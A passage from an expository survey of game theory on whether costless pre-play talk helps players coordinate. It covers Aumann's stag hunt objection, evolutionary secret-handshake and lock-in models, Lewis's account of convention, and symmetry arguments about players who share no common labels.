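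This result is harsher than Lo's, because a high enough chance of high costs makes investment impossible whatever the speaker says. Lo explains that in her model, a speaker who says "invest" without meaning it is merely pessimistic about the listener, and the probability of meeting such a speaker is not fixed. Baliga and Morris's conclusion therefore applies when the listener has a definite and substantial reason to suspect the speaker. It is less clear that Calliope has one, because nothing in the payoffs of the stag hunt makes anyone prefer rabbits unless she doubts her partner.

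### Believing whenever possible

Schlag and Vida reach the opposite conclusion about the stag hunt, at least when talk comes before action. In their model, the listener believes any message that belongs to a credible language. Suppose Artemis tells Calliope which animal she will hunt, stag or rabbit. If Calliope believes her, both do best by hunting the animal she named. Either message can therefore be true and believed, which makes the language credible. Artemis then says "stag", and stag-stag is the only possible outcome.

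There is also an equilibrium in which Artemis says nothing informative and both players hunt stag, because both know she could have announced that she would hunt stag and been believed.

The result changes if Artemis speaks after she has secretly chosen what to hunt. A hunter who has chosen rabbits would then claim to have chosen stag, so the language that names each animal is no longer credible. Only an uninformative language is credible, and all three equilibria of the stag hunt remain possible (stag-stag, rabbit-rabbit, and the one in which each hunts stag with probability 7/8). In the 2015 version, Schlag and Vida also consider a stag hunt in which a rabbit hunter gets 7 whatever the partner does. There, talk leads to stag-stag even when it comes after the choice, because nobody who has chosen rabbits has a reason to lie.

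Schlag and Vida agree with Farrell that the order of talking and deciding matters, and they are more definite than he was about what happens when the message comes first. But they assume the point that Aumann disputes. In their model, when talk comes first, a language counts as credible if its messages are self-committing. Artemis can't have settled on rabbits before she says "stag", because the model assumes she speaks before deciding. Schlag and Vida say that a willingness to believe others makes most sense among players who know each other, and serves as a benchmark for strangers.

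### How much the objection proves

Aumann's argument shows that an agreement to hunt stag guarantees nothing, even between two rational hunters who understand each other perfectly. Lo's analysis supports this, because rabbit-rabbit survives every round of deletion. But stag-stag and the rule of taking the speaker at her word also survive, so Lo's result leaves open whether talk has an effect.

Aumann's conclusion that talk has no effect requires every hunter who is set on rabbits to say "stag". Farrell and Rabin doubt that people lie this consistently. They cite a bargaining experiment in which people who could talk did better than the theoretical maximum for players who lie whenever lying benefits them, and they take this as a sign that some people tell the truth even when they have a reason to lie. Charness mentions a 1996 model by Hurkens in which sending a message lowers the speaker's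 payoff, and the speaker always gets her preferred outcome however small the reduction. Charness argues that if lying makes people even slightly uncomfortable, that model predicts that the hunters will reach stag-stag.

How much honesty the hunters need depends on what Calliope thought beforehand. The limit of one liar in every seven rabbit hunters applies when she thought stag and rabbit equally likely. If she was already 80 per cent sure of stag, a promise persuades her even if four in seven of them would lie, because

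0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2 × 4/7) = 7/8.

A listener who would have hunted rabbits without the promise can reasonably hunt stag after hearing it. Farrell and Rabin, who "see the force of Aumann's argument", still suspected that talk would do a good deal to help the hunters coordinate. Charness's experiment supports them, since most pairs coordinated on stag when the speaker sent the message before acting. Evolutionary models avoid the objection because their players copy whatever has earned high payoffs, without considering why a partner sent a signal.

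## The case that efficient play can evolve from signals without meaning

Around 1990, several game theorists began to study cheap talk without assuming that the players share a language or think about each other's motives. They borrowed a model from evolutionary biology in which members of a large population repeatedly meet in pairs to play the same game. Each member follows a fixed strategy. Strategies that earn more become more common, either because their users have more offspring or because others copy them. A signal in these models is anything one player can display and another can notice. Banerjee and Weibull (2000), in *Neutrally Stable Outcomes in Cheap-Talk Coordination Games*, suggest feathers or clothes as examples.

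The main question is whether a strategy that everyone follows can survive when a few newcomers do something else. John Maynard Smith and George Price proposed the standard test in 1973. A strategy is evolutionarily stable if the residents who follow it earn more than any small enough group of newcomers who follow a different one. A weaker version, neutral stability, requires only that such newcomers never earn more than the residents.

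Without signals, both equilibria of the stag hunt are evolutionarily stable. If everyone hunts rabbits, newcomers who hunt stag do better only once they make up more than 7/8 of the population, so a small group of them dies out.

### The secret handshake

In *Efficiency in Evolutionary Games*, Robson (1990) showed that a costless signal changes this result. Suppose the residents hunt rabbits and never whistle. The newcomers whistle before each hunt, then hunt stag if their partner whistles too and rabbits otherwise. The whistle means nothing to the residents, who hunt rabbits whatever they hear. Robson called this signal a secret handshake, because newcomers can use it to recognise one another and play the better equilibrium together.

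An impostor could take advantage of this by whistling and then hunting rabbits. These are the payoffs in Aumann's stag hunt to each kind of player:

| | Meets a resident | Meets a newcomer | Meets an impostor |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Resident** | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| **Newcomer** | 7 | 9 | 0 |
| **Impostor** | 7 | 8 | 7 |

If there are no impostors and the newcomers make up a share *s* of the population, they earn 7 + 2*s* on average and the residents earn 7. The newcomers do better however few they are, so they spread until everyone whistles and hunts stag. They don't need to start as 7/8 of the population, because with the whistle they avoid waiting alone for a stag.

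Now suppose that impostors make up a share *i* of the population. They earn 7 + *s*, and the newcomers earn 7 + 2*s* − 7*i*. Impostors do better than residents, but they do worse than newcomers as long as there is less than one impostor for every seven newcomers. This is the same 7/8 threshold as before, applied to the whistlers alone. If newcomers make up more than 7/8 of the whistlers, the impostors' share of the whistlers shrinks, and once the newcomers have taken over, an impostor earns 8 while everyone else earns 9. If newcomers start out below 7/8, the impostors multiply faster and the whistle stops working.

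In Farrell and Rabin's version of the prisoner's dilemma, the residents all slack and earn 6. Newcomers whistle and work hard with anyone else who whistles. Impostors whistle but slack, and they earn more than the newcomers however many impostors there are.

| | Meets a resident | Meets a newcomer | Meets an impostor |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Resident** | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| **Newcomer** | 6 | 7 | 5 |
| **Impostor** | 6 | 8 | 6 |

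The newcomers earn 6 + *s* − *i* and the impostors earn 6 + 2*s*, which is always more. The newcomers can spread at first, but a single impostor can start a decline that ends with everyone slacking. The handshake lasts in the stag hunt because a promise to hunt stag, unlike a promise to work hard, is self-committing.

### Rabbit hunters who learn to whistle

Aumann objected that a self-committing promise is not enough if a rabbit hunter also gains from making it. Robson's argument seems to avoid this objection because nobody in the population considers why anyone whistles. Amaya (2004), in *An Evolutionary Analysis of Pre-Play Communication and Efficiency in Games*, shows that the objection applies again if people can change their signals faster than their actions. A manufacturer, for example, seldom opens or closes a factory but can change what it tells other firms at any time.

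In Amaya's model, each player has the equipment for one action or for both. Equipment changes slowly, while messages adjust almost immediately. Suppose the residents own only rabbit traps, and a few newcomers with both kinds of equipment arrive and whistle. Before the newcomers can multiply, the residents start whistling too, because a rabbit hunter gets 8 instead of 7 when her partner hunts stag. The newcomers can no longer tell who can hunt stag, so rabbit-rabbit remains stable. Stag-stag is also stable.

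Amaya then changes one payoff, so that a rabbit hunter whose partner hunts stag gets 6 instead of 8. The residents now have no reason to copy the whistle, and only stag-stag is stable. Rabbit-rabbit is the risk-dominant equilibrium in both versions, so risk dominance does not explain the difference. The difference depends on whether the game is self-signaling, as does Aumann's argument. Evolution therefore overcomes Aumann's objection only if rabbit hunters do not learn the signal faster than the newcomers spread.

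### Reaching the efficient equilibrium in small steps

Robson assumed that the newcomers have a signal nobody else uses. Wärneryd (1991) showed that an ordinary message can serve as that signal. He studied strategies without randomising in two-action games where players get nothing unless their actions match. If everyone follows the same strategy, everyone sends the same message, so any other message is available to newcomers. *When Does Evolution Lead to Efficiency in Communication Games?* (Schlag 1994) reports Wärneryd's finding that such a strategy is neutrally stable only if it earns the highest possible payoff. Matsui (1991) reached a similar conclusion for two populations whose members gradually switch to the best response to current behaviour.

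Kim and Sobel (1995), in *An Evolutionary Approach to Pre-Play Communication*, gave the most complete version of the argument. Their population is finite and has two equal groups, one for each role in the game. In the stag hunt, there would be a group of Artemises and a group of Calliopes. Strategies involve no randomising. In every round, each player meets everyone in the other group once, with both partners sending their messages at the same time. One player may then change strategy, subject to four assumptions:

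1. Only one player may change in each round.
2. A player with the lowest payoff in his or her role has some chance of being the one who changes.
3. That player has some chance of adopting any strategy that would do at least as well against the current population.
4. Nobody adopts a strategy that would do worse.

The third assumption allows a strategy to replace another that earns the same payoff. Responses to a message that nobody sends don't affect anyone's payoff, so they can change freely over time, which Kim and Sobel call drift.

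Suppose that everyone says "blip" and hunts rabbits whatever they hear. The population can reach stag-stag as follows:

1. One by one, the Calliopes adopt a rule of hunting stag if they hear "blop". They lose nothing, because nobody says it.
2. Once all the Calliopes have changed, an Artemis who says "blop" and hunts stag gets 9 from every meeting instead of 7. The other Artemises switch to her strategy one at a time.
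3. Every meeting now pays 9 to both players, and nobody will accept less. Artemis can get 9 only when Calliope gets 9 too, so no change that one player is willing to make can hurt the other group.

An impostor can interrupt the first step. As soon as one Calliope would hunt stag after "blop", an Artemis who says "blop" and hunts rabbits gets 8 from her and 7 from everyone else. The trusting Calliope gets 0 from the impostor, so she has a reason to go back to rabbits. But the process never stops, and each attempt has some chance of changing all the Calliopes before an impostor appears. One successful attempt is enough, because the population cannot leave stag-stag once it gets there.

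Kim and Sobel's theorem covers all games with common interests, meaning games in which one pair of payoffs gives both players more than any other outcome does. They call a set of population states stable if the process never leaves it once inside and no smaller set within it has the same property. If the players have at least two messages, Kim and Sobel prove two propositions about these games:

- The set of all states in which everyone gets the efficient payoff is stable.
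- There is only one stable set.

Together, these mean that a population starting anywhere reaches the efficient payoff with probability one and stays there. The first assumption matters because several players changing at once could take the population away from that payoff.

The stag hunt has common interests because 9 is more than either player gets in any other outcome. The restaurant game does too, although it has three equally good places to meet, each giving both players 3. The theorem therefore predicts that a population of Susans and Robertos will eventually always meet, but not where they will meet or which words they will use. All the patterns of successful meeting belong to the same stable set, so the population can drift from one restaurant or code to another without anyone failing to meet.

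Kim and Sobel also consider the case where only one group can speak. If the speaker can get her highest payoff only in a strict equilibrium, she always gets it in the long run. Artemis gets stag-stag, and if only Pat speaks in the battle of the sexes, Pat and Chris end up at the opera. Lo reached the same result for Pat by assuming a common language, which Kim and Sobel do not assume.

The theorem establishes much less when the players' interests conflict. If everyone in the prisoner's dilemma slacks, the Robertos can drift towards working hard when they hear an unused message. The Susans then send that message and slack, which gives them 8 and the Robertos 5. When the Robertos get a chance to change, they slack again, and later the same thing can happen with the roles reversed. Kim and Sobel prove that every efficient outcome of any game recurs infinitely often, but they can't say how much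 time the population spends at such an outcome. They conclude that their model does not narrow predictions for games without common interests.

They also can't say how long a population takes to reach stag-stag, but they suspect it could be a long time. Their proof requires one whole group to change while the other doesn't, and Schlag points out that the chance of this approaches zero as the population grows.

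### A population with no spare signals

In 1993 Schlag found that a population can also be stuck permanently if all its messages are already in use. Heller (2014), in *Language, Meaning, and Games*, gives an example with three actions, *a*, *b* and *c*. Two players get 3 each if both choose *a*, 2 each if both choose *b*, 1 each if both choose *c*, and nothing if their choices differ. The players come from a single population and have no separate roles.

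Suppose there are four messages and everyone sends each of them equally often. If two players happen to send the same message, both choose *c*. Otherwise, both choose *b*. They send the same message one time in four, so their average payoff is

(1/4 × 1) + (3/4 × 2) = 7/4.

They would get 3 if everyone chose *a*, and yet this strategy is evolutionarily stable. Newcomers could try three things:

- **Choosing different actions.** A resident who has sent the same message as the newcomer chooses *c*, and one who has sent a different message chooses *b*. The newcomer gets nothing from a resident unless she does the same.
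- **Sending some messages more often than others.** This makes no difference when newcomers meet residents. But when two newcomers meet, their messages match more often, and they get 1 more often. If they always send the first message, they get 1 from each other, while residents still average 7/4 against them.
- **Using a message as a handshake.** Suppose that newcomers always send the first message and choose *a* if they hear it. A quarter of residents send that message too, and then choose *c*. The newcomer gets nothing from them, which reduces her average against residents from 7/4 to 3/2. She gets 3 when she meets another newcomer, but that happens too seldom to make up the loss unless more than one player in seven is a newcomer.

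The whistle worked for the stag hunters because no resident whistled. In this population, residents already send every message a newcomer might use. Schlag calls this "lock in".

Kim and Sobel's population can escape it because the Artemises never meet each other, so all of them can drift to the same message without losing anything. That leaves other messages unused. Schlag proves that with two separate populations whose players have common interests, only efficient play is stable. With a single population, efficient play is still stable, but inefficient strategies can be too.

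Kim and Sobel regard the difficulties of the single population as artificial. Their result still holds there if there is always an unused message for each member and everyone has some chance to change strategy in each round. Schlag thinks having this many messages is more plausible in a small population. But many coordination problems don't come with roles. *Communication, Coordination, and Efficiency in Evolutionary One-Population Models* (Hurkens and Schlag, 1999) gives the examples of going through a door, choosing which hand to shake and deciding how many times to kiss someone in greeting.

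The loss from lock-in depends on the game. Banerjee and Weibull worked out every neutrally stable payoff for coordination games with two actions. Apart from the two equilibrium payoffs, each arises when players send a group of messages equally often. Players who send different messages play the good equilibrium, and players who send the same message play the bad one. Banerjee and Weibull call these messages "polite" to each other. If the good equilibrium has a payoff of 2, the bad one has a payoff of 1 and the group has *n* messages, the average payoff is 2 − 1/*n*. In the stag hunt, the average is 9 − 2/*n*, which is 8 with two messages and 8.8 with ten. A population of hunters with plenty of messages can therefore get locked into a slightly inefficient pattern, but not a very inefficient one.

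In the three-action game, the payoff with *n* messages is 2 − 1/*n*, which stays below 2 however many messages there are, although 3 is available. But Hurkens and Schlag show that the pattern becomes easier to disrupt as the number of messages grows. Each message comes from a smaller fraction of the residents, so newcomers who use one to recognize each other lose less. In Heller's game, newcomers can disrupt the pattern only if they make up more than 1/(*n* + 3) of the population. That is one in seven with four messages and less than one in a hundred with a hundred.

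A better pattern, in which players choose *b* if their messages match and *a* otherwise, is much harder to disrupt. Its payoff is 3 − 1/*n*, and newcomers of this kind would have to make up more than two fifths of the population to disrupt it, however many messages there are. If small groups of newcomers arrive from time to time and there are many messages, the population is unlikely to stay for long in a pattern with a payoff much below 3. Hurkens and Schlag don't find the inefficient patterns particularly plausible as descriptions of real behaviour. They take these patterns as a sign that something besides cheap talk explains why people usually reach the good outcome in such simple games.

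### Punishing an unfamiliar signal

Even an unused message doesn't help newcomers if the residents punish anyone who sends it. Suppose that two players get 2 each if both choose GOOD, 1 each if both choose BAD, and nothing otherwise. The residents choose BAD with each other, but when they hear an unfamiliar message they choose GOOD one time in three. A newcomer who sends that message then expects 2/3 from a resident whichever action she chooses. Residents get 1 from each other, so a small group of newcomers would die out.

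In Banerjee and Weibull's analysis, the bad equilibrium is neutrally stable whenever residents can push a newcomer's payoff below their own. Rabbit hunters can't do this, because a newcomer who hunts rabbits gets at least 7 whatever the residents do, so their only defence against newcomers who whistle is to start whistling too.

Punishment also tends to disappear. Residents neither gain nor lose by threatening to punish a message that nobody sends, so they can drift towards ignoring it. Banerjee and Weibull accept that this may happen in the very long run but think it unlikely in the medium run, so they use neutral stability. Evolutionary stability, a stricter test, rules out every equilibrium that leaves a message unused because of this drift, including the efficient one taken as a single strategy. Theorists who use the stricter test, such as Schlag, therefore apply it to the whole set of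 efficient strategies.

### A slight preference for honesty

Demichelis and Weibull (2008) propose a way to prevent lock-in in *Language, Meaning and Games*, the paper on which Heller was commenting. They restore a shared language and assume that people have a lexicographic preference for honesty. Players compare their payoffs first and consider honesty only if the payoffs are exactly equal.

Demichelis and Weibull require the language to have a message promising each action and at least one message that promises nothing. In the stag hunt, the players might say "stag", "rabbit" or "I promise nothing". With these assumptions, at least one message must be unused in any equilibrium. To see why, suppose that players use all three:

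1. In equilibrium, every message in use must earn the same payoff, because otherwise players would stop sending the less profitable ones.
2. "I promise nothing" is never a lie. A player who sometimes lied could send it instead and get the same payoff honestly, so she would prefer to. Nobody lies, then, in such an equilibrium.
3. Everyone who says "stag" must therefore hunt stag, and everyone who says "rabbit" must hunt rabbits. But when a player who has said "stag" meets one who has said "rabbit", she gets 0 and could get 7 by breaking her promise. This contradicts the assumption that the players were in equilibrium.

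Newcomers can use an unused message as a secret handshake to hunt stag together, so rabbit-rabbit is unstable. Demichelis and Weibull prove that in a coordination game with a single best equilibrium, only the payoff from that equilibrium is evolutionarily stable. They apply the result to Aumann's stag hunt and conclude that a population of rabbit hunters would eventually move to stag-stag.

The result doesn't require people to be honest. In one equilibrium, everyone says "rabbit" and hunts stag, but hunts rabbits if their partner says something else. Demichelis and Weibull compare this to two friends who jokingly say "let us meet at the bad restaurant", each knowing that the other will go to the good one.

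Heller argues that the result comes from the tie-breaking rule and has little to do with honesty. He returns to the game that pays 3, 2 or 1 and adds a small penalty for lying that players weigh against their payoffs. Each action has one message that promises it, and one further message promises nothing. Players still choose *c* if their messages match and *b* otherwise, so promising *a* always means lying, which a player can avoid by promising nothing.

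The population can compensate by sending the more dishonest messages slightly less often. A rarer message matches the partner's message less often, so it leads to *c* less often and earns more. If each lie costs 0.04, the approximate figures are:

| Message | How often players send it | Chance that it is a lie | Payoff before the cost of lying | Payoff after the cost of lying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
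| **Promises nothing** | 27% | 0% | 1.73 | 1.73 |
| **Promises *a*** | 23% | 100% | 1.77 | 1.73 |
| **Promises *b*** | 26% | 26% | 1.74 | 1.73 |
| **Promises *c*** | 24% | 76% | 1.76 | 1.73 |

All four messages remain in use, and Heller shows that the inefficient strategy is still evolutionarily stable. A tie-breaking preference prevents this adjustment, because for a player who cares about honesty only when payoffs are equal, a little more payoff cannot exactly offset a little dishonesty. Heller adds that other tie-breakers would work just as well. If one message were slightly harder to pronounce and players cared about this only when payoffs were equal, they would stop using it, and newcomers could then use it to recognize one another.

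Small costs that people weigh against other things seem more realistic than costs that matter only in an exact tie, so Heller's objection is strong. It weakens the case less in the stag hunt, where lock-in with many messages lowers the hunters' payoffs by only a fraction of a point.

### Messages that bind

Hurkens and Schlag prevent lock-in by letting players make binding public commitments to an action, which are not cheap talk. Only the efficient payoff is then stable. While nobody commits, responses to commitment can drift until everyone would match a committed player's action. A newcomer who commits to the best action then gets the highest payoff with everyone.

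They also get efficient play from a weaker device, in which a player can visibly refuse to listen, for example by taping her ears. This shows that she has already chosen an action, but not which one. If nobody tapes their ears, the way players would respond to someone who did can drift until everyone would choose the best action. A player then does better by taping her ears and choosing that action.

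Hurkens and Schlag also consider promises that bind only some of the time. In a game with two actions, where the good equilibrium pays twice as much as the bad one, efficiency is guaranteed only if a promise binds between a third and a half of the time. If it binds less often, messages are close to cheap talk and the population can get stuck in inefficient play. If it binds more often, sending a message is almost the same as choosing an action, so the bad equilibrium is stable, as it is in the game without talk.

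### Equilibria that survive another conversation

Lock-in is possible because the population has a fixed list of messages. Heller and Kuzmics, who model players with private preferences, assume that players can always talk again. An equilibrium is communication-proof if, after the players have exchanged messages, further talk could not lead them to another equilibrium that is better for at least one of them and worse for neither.

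Heller's inefficient strategy fails this test. Two players who have sent the same message are about to choose *c* and get 1 each, but both would gain by using a new round of talk to move to *a*. If all players know each other's payoffs, the communication-proof equilibria are the Pareto-efficient ones, so in the stag hunt both players hunt stag.

Heller and Kuzmics also give this test an evolutionary interpretation. Suppose a population is in a poor equilibrium and a few people try an additional signal. If the signal lets them do better with each other while they treat everyone else as before, their behavior spreads. When people have private preferences, Heller and Kuzmics count only handshakes that benefit those who use them, given what they already know about their own preferences. They think someone is unlikely to join a handshake that hurts her just because it would have looked attractive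 before she knew what she wanted.

They describe two cases in which people seem to have found such signals. Pedestrians who are about to collide move slightly to one side, tilt their heads or glance in the direction they want to go. In a series of US radio spectrum auctions in 1997, firms that had almost no way to communicate used the last digits of their bids to show which regions they preferred, and managed to collude.

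Heller and Kuzmics's result that players always coordinate in communication-proof equilibria depends on each player's preferred outcome also being the less risky one for that player. If some players have preferences like those in a stag hunt, where the better equilibrium is riskier, then equilibria in which players sometimes fail to coordinate can also be communication-proof.

### Settled populations and single encounters

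All these results concern populations whose members play the same game many times. In Kim and Sobel's model, Calliope becomes willing to hunt stag after "blop" through a long series of changes, most of which happen while nobody is saying the word. Artemis learns that "blop" works from the higher payoffs of people who say it. If the two are strangers who meet only once, Calliope has no earlier payoffs to learn from when Artemis says "blop", and strategies have had no time to drift.

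Robson's newcomers also gain only when they meet each other. If one player in a hundred is a newcomer, a newcomer earns 7.02 on average, compared with 7 for a resident. That advantage is enough for her strategy to spread over many generations, but in 99 meetings out of 100 her partner ignores her whistle and they both hunt rabbits. The hundredth meeting succeeds because both players already follow the same rule. They recognize each other by the whistle, but nobody learns the rule from it.

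Two populations can also settle on different patterns. In one, the Susans and Robertos might always go to Eatery 2. In the other, they might go to Eatery 3 after "blip" and to Eatery 1 after "blop". Both patterns are fully efficient, but a Susan from the first population and a Roberto from the second would miss each other whatever she said.

Kim and Sobel's stable set even includes states in which everyone hunts stag whatever they hear. A population may need an unused signal to switch from hunting rabbits to hunting stag, and then no longer need it. A visitor who knew that her partner came from such a population would have good reason to hunt stag because of the population's history, and her partner's message would add nothing.

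## The regress: the meaning of a signal is itself a convention

If Susan and Roberto come from populations with different codes, they might first try to explain their words to each other. Susan could explain that by "blip" she means Eatery 2. But Roberto can follow the explanation only if he already understands "Eatery 2", and in that case Susan doesn't need "blip".

To coordinate by talking, players must give the same meaning to the same words. Other meanings would work equally well, so settling on one is another coordination game. If the players try to choose a meaning by talking, they need words for the possible meanings, and they must already agree on what those words mean.

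Susan can match her three words to the three restaurants in six ways, each of which is a possible code. If she and Roberto each pick a code at random, they do no better than if they had said nothing. If they try to choose a code by naming it, they need six more words, which they can match to the codes in 720 ways.

### Quine's doubt

Philosophers discussed this regress long before game theorists studied cheap talk. In 1921, Bertrand Russell joked about a "parliament of hitherto speechless elders" agreeing to call a cow a cow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) quotes this passage alongside W. V. Quine's question, "What is convention when there can be no thought of convening?" John Locke had written of tacit agreements, in which matters stand as if people had agreed. But it is hard to see what even an imaginary agreement would be if the parties had no language in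 which to make it.

The philosopher David Lewis gives the fullest reply in *Convention* (1969). He first sets out the opposing argument, which he credits to Quine and Morton White. In this argument, conventions are agreements, and none of us ever agreed to use words as we do. If our ancestors did, we have forgotten it, so their agreement can hardly explain what we do now. The first agreement also could not have created language, because the people making it would already have needed some. Quine and White concluded that our use of language conforms to regularities, but that calling them conventions explains nothing.

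Quine made a similar argument about logic. There are infinitely many logical truths, but people can stipulate only finitely many statements. To get the rest, they must reason from what they have stipulated, which already requires logic.

### Lewis's answer

Lewis accepted that language could not have begun with an agreement, but he denied that conventions need one. In a coordination game, players need compatible expectations about each other. Agreement is a good way to produce these expectations, but there are others.

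One source is salience, Lewis's term for what makes a focal point stand out. An equilibrium is salient if it is unique in some way that the players will notice and expect each other to notice. It need not be the best one, and could even be uniquely bad. Another source is precedent. Suppose Susan and Roberto met by luck at Eatery 2 yesterday. Each may go back today, hoping that the other will. If they meet again, they have two precedents, and each has more reason to expect the other there tomorrow.

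Lewis initially defines a convention as a regularity in how people behave in a recurring coordination problem, where everyone conforms, expects everyone else to conform, and prefers to conform as long as the others do. It doesn't matter how the regularity began. One of his examples, taken from David Hume, is two rowers who fall into a rhythm. Another comes from his home town of Oberlin, Ohio, where the telephone company cut off local calls after three minutes and residents came to expect the original caller to ring back.

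Lewis treats language in the same way. People in parts of Wales speak Welsh because they expect their neighbours to, and would want to speak something else if their neighbours did. As Barr (2004) summarises the theory, a vocabulary grows out of a community's recurring need to communicate about particular things. In Lewis's theory, a signalling system is a rule for the speaker and a rule for the hearer that fit together. Each of Susan's six codes becomes a signalling system if Roberto interprets her words by the same code. Which of the six they use is a matter of convention, and they could have arrived at it by accident, so the regress stops at something other than talk.

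Aumann's objection hardly arises in the games Lewis has in mind. Lewis requires a coordination problem to have at least two equilibria in which nobody would have been better off if any one player, whether himself or another, had acted differently. In Aumann's stag hunt, only stag-stag meets this condition. At rabbit-rabbit, Artemis would gain a point if Calliope alone had hunted stag, which gives her a motive for a false promise. Lewis does say that Rousseau's hunters follow a convention if they always catch rabbits, but in his version a rabbit hunter does equally well whatever the others hunt. He also writes that people can agree by declaring their intentions, because each will want to do what he has led the others to expect. This relies on self-commitment, which is a safer basis for trust in his games than in Aumann's.

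### What a precedent shows

A precedent helps only if the players draw the same lesson from it. Lewis gives the example of two people whose call is cut off. Yesterday I called you, and I rang back when we lost the connection. Today you called me, and we were cut off again. If the precedent is that I ring back, I should do it again, but if it is that the original caller rings back, you should. Lewis accepts that any precedent resembles a new situation in countless ways, and says that precedents are useful only because people mostly notice the same resemblances.

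In *Rationality, coordination, and convention* (1990), the philosopher Margaret Gilbert argued that rational players will not necessarily coordinate even with a successful precedent. If Susan and Roberto met at Eatery 2 yesterday, each should return only if the other will, so yesterday's meeting gives neither of them an independent reason to go. Gilbert suggested that rational expectations may require commitments like those that agreements create. If she is right, players who can rely only on their rationality face the regress again.

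The economists Goyal and Janssen (1996), in *Can We Rationally Learn to Coordinate?*, sharpen the problem with an example adapted from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. One player calls her two actions TOP and BOTTOM, while the other calls his TOTTOM and BOP. TOTTOM is the action she calls TOP until a certain date, and the one she calls BOTTOM after it. Suppose they coordinate on the last day before the change and both decide to stick to the same action. The next day she plays TOP and he plays TOTTOM, which is now the action she calls BOTTOM, so they fail to coordinate and each can accuse the other of having switched.

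Nobody talks like this, which supports Lewis's account as a description of people, but it also means that his answer depends on how people happen to think. Lewis explains how a convention of language can exist without an agreement, but he doesn't show that two players with nothing in common could start one.

### The symmetry constraint

Haller and Crawford (1990), in *Learning How to Cooperate*, formalized the idea of having nothing in common. They studied repeated coordination games whose players have identical preferences but don't know how their partners will choose among several equilibria. They looked for the best strategies that satisfy a symmetry constraint, which the literature calls attainability. Players must treat alike any actions that nothing in their common experience tells apart, and players whose positions are indistinguishable must follow the same strategy. If the players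 have common names for all the actions, the constraint rules out nothing, and players following the best strategies coordinate at once.

*Hidden Symmetries and Focal Points* (Alós-Ferrer and Kuzmics, 2008) gives an example that shows why the constraint is reasonable. Four players sit around a table with four identical objects on it. Each must choose an object without communicating, and each wins $12 if they all choose the same one. Each player hires a game theorist for advice. A game theorist can label the objects A, B, C and D, but advising her client to take A would be pointless, because another game theorist may have given that label to a different object. The only sensible advice is to choose each object with probability 1/4. All four players then choose the same object with probability (1/4)³, or 1/64.

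Consultants who follow this reasoning treat equivalent actions equally and give equivalent players the same advice. Their advice to choose at random is also an equilibrium, because no player can do better when everyone else follows it.

The consultants' clients cannot talk. The two derivations below add talk, one to the restaurant game and one to the stag hunt. Neither has a published source, but both use Haller and Crawford's constraint or something with the same effect.

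### Equally good actions with private names

Suppose there are *K* equally good actions, and Susan and Roberto succeed only if they choose the same one. Each has a private name for every action. A lottery assigned Roberto's names, so to Susan, any name he uses is equally likely to refer to any of the *K* actions. They can talk in fluent English for as long as they like and mention their private names, but they can't point at an action, describe it or say anything else that depends on which one it is.

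1. What each of them says depends on what they have already heard, on their plans and perhaps on a coin toss. None of this depends on how the lottery turned out, so the conversation carries no information about which action has which of Roberto's names.
2. When they stop talking, Susan chooses one of her names and Roberto chooses one of his. These choices don't depend on the lottery either.
3. The name Roberto chose is therefore still equally likely to belong to each of the *K* actions. Exactly one of them is the action Susan chose.

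The chance that the players match is 1/*K*, however long they talk. In the restaurant game, it is one in three, the same as without talk.

This derivation assumes nothing about rationality. It also doesn't assume that the players treat the actions alike, because the lottery has the same effect as that constraint. Susan and Roberto could spend a year planning their conversation, and the result would be the same if the lottery took place afterwards. They don't need to be strangers in any other respect either. If Susan says, "Let's both go to the place we call A," Roberto can understand the sentence, know that she is sincere and do as she asks, but they still meet only one time in three.

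Goyal and Janssen would call this a lack of common labelling. Each of Susan's names corresponds to exactly one of Roberto's, but neither of them knows which one. They reserve "no common language" for harder cases such as TOP and TOTTOM, where no fixed correspondence exists.

### A stag hunt with interchangeable messages

Artemis and Calliope can tell stag from rabbit by the payoffs, so they don't need names for the actions. Suppose each simultaneously sends one of *n* messages, once. They can tell whether two messages are the same, but nothing in their common experience distinguishes one message from another. The symmetry constraint now applies to the messages.

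1. A hunter must send every message with probability 1/*n*, whatever she plans to hunt. If hunters set on stag preferred "blip" to "blop", they would be treating the two differently.
2. Calliope must respond to "blip" and "blip" as she would to "blop" and "blop", since exchanging the words changes nothing she can recognise. In the same way, she must respond alike to every pair of different messages. Her action can therefore depend only on whether the two messages matched.
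3. If Artemis is set on stag, her message matches Calliope's with probability 1/*n*. If she is set on rabbits, the probability is also 1/*n*. A match therefore says nothing about her intentions, and neither does a mismatch.

If Calliope thought beforehand that Artemis was equally likely to hunt stag or rabbits, Bayes' rule gives her the probability of stag after a match:

(1/2 × 1/*n*) / (1/2 × 1/*n* + 1/2 × 1/*n*) = 1/2.

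After a mismatch, the probability that the other hunter will hunt stag is also one half, and she needs it to be at least 7/8 to hunt stag herself. In Aumann's argument, the promise to hunt stag is uninformative because every hunter would make it, but here no message amounts to a promise.

The hunters can still coordinate under this constraint. They can ignore the messages and both hunt stag, because the payoffs already make stag-stag better for both. They can also use the messages as a shared coin toss, as Banerjee and Weibull's "polite" populations do when they play the better equilibrium only after different messages. That works when both hunters already follow the same rule, and exchanging messages doesn't give them one.

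### Ways out, and what each one gives up

Both results depend on strict assumptions, and there are four familiar ways to escape them.

A message can resemble or point at an action. Susan can point at Eatery 2 through the window, and Artemis can hold her hands to her head like antlers. Allowing Susan to point drops the restaurant game's assumption that nothing said depends on which restaurant is which, and allowing Artemis's gesture drops the stag hunt's assumption that the messages are interchangeable. Calliope may still not believe the gesture, since a rabbit hunter could make it too.

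Alós-Ferrer and Kuzmics change one of their four objects so that it pays *x* dollars instead of 12. With two players, choosing at random among the other three gives each an average of $4. Two players who can't talk should therefore choose the odd object, which they can both identify, whenever *x* is more than 4, even if it pays only $5. This example drops the assumption that all the actions are equally good. The derivation for the stag hunt never made that assumption, so it is unaffected.

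A visible difference works the same way. If one of the four objects has a different shape, players can pick it out even if they have never seen either shape before. If there are two objects of each shape, unfamiliar shapes don't help, because the players have no way to know which shape to prefer.

If whistling takes effort and silence doesn't, the two are no longer interchangeable, though the whistle is then no longer strictly cheap talk. Calliope's guess that an unfamiliar noise proposes stag depends on the noise standing out in some such way from silence or from other noises. Unequal effort doesn't help Susan and Roberto when the restaurants are equally good, because knowing which word is easiest to say doesn't connect that word with a restaurant.

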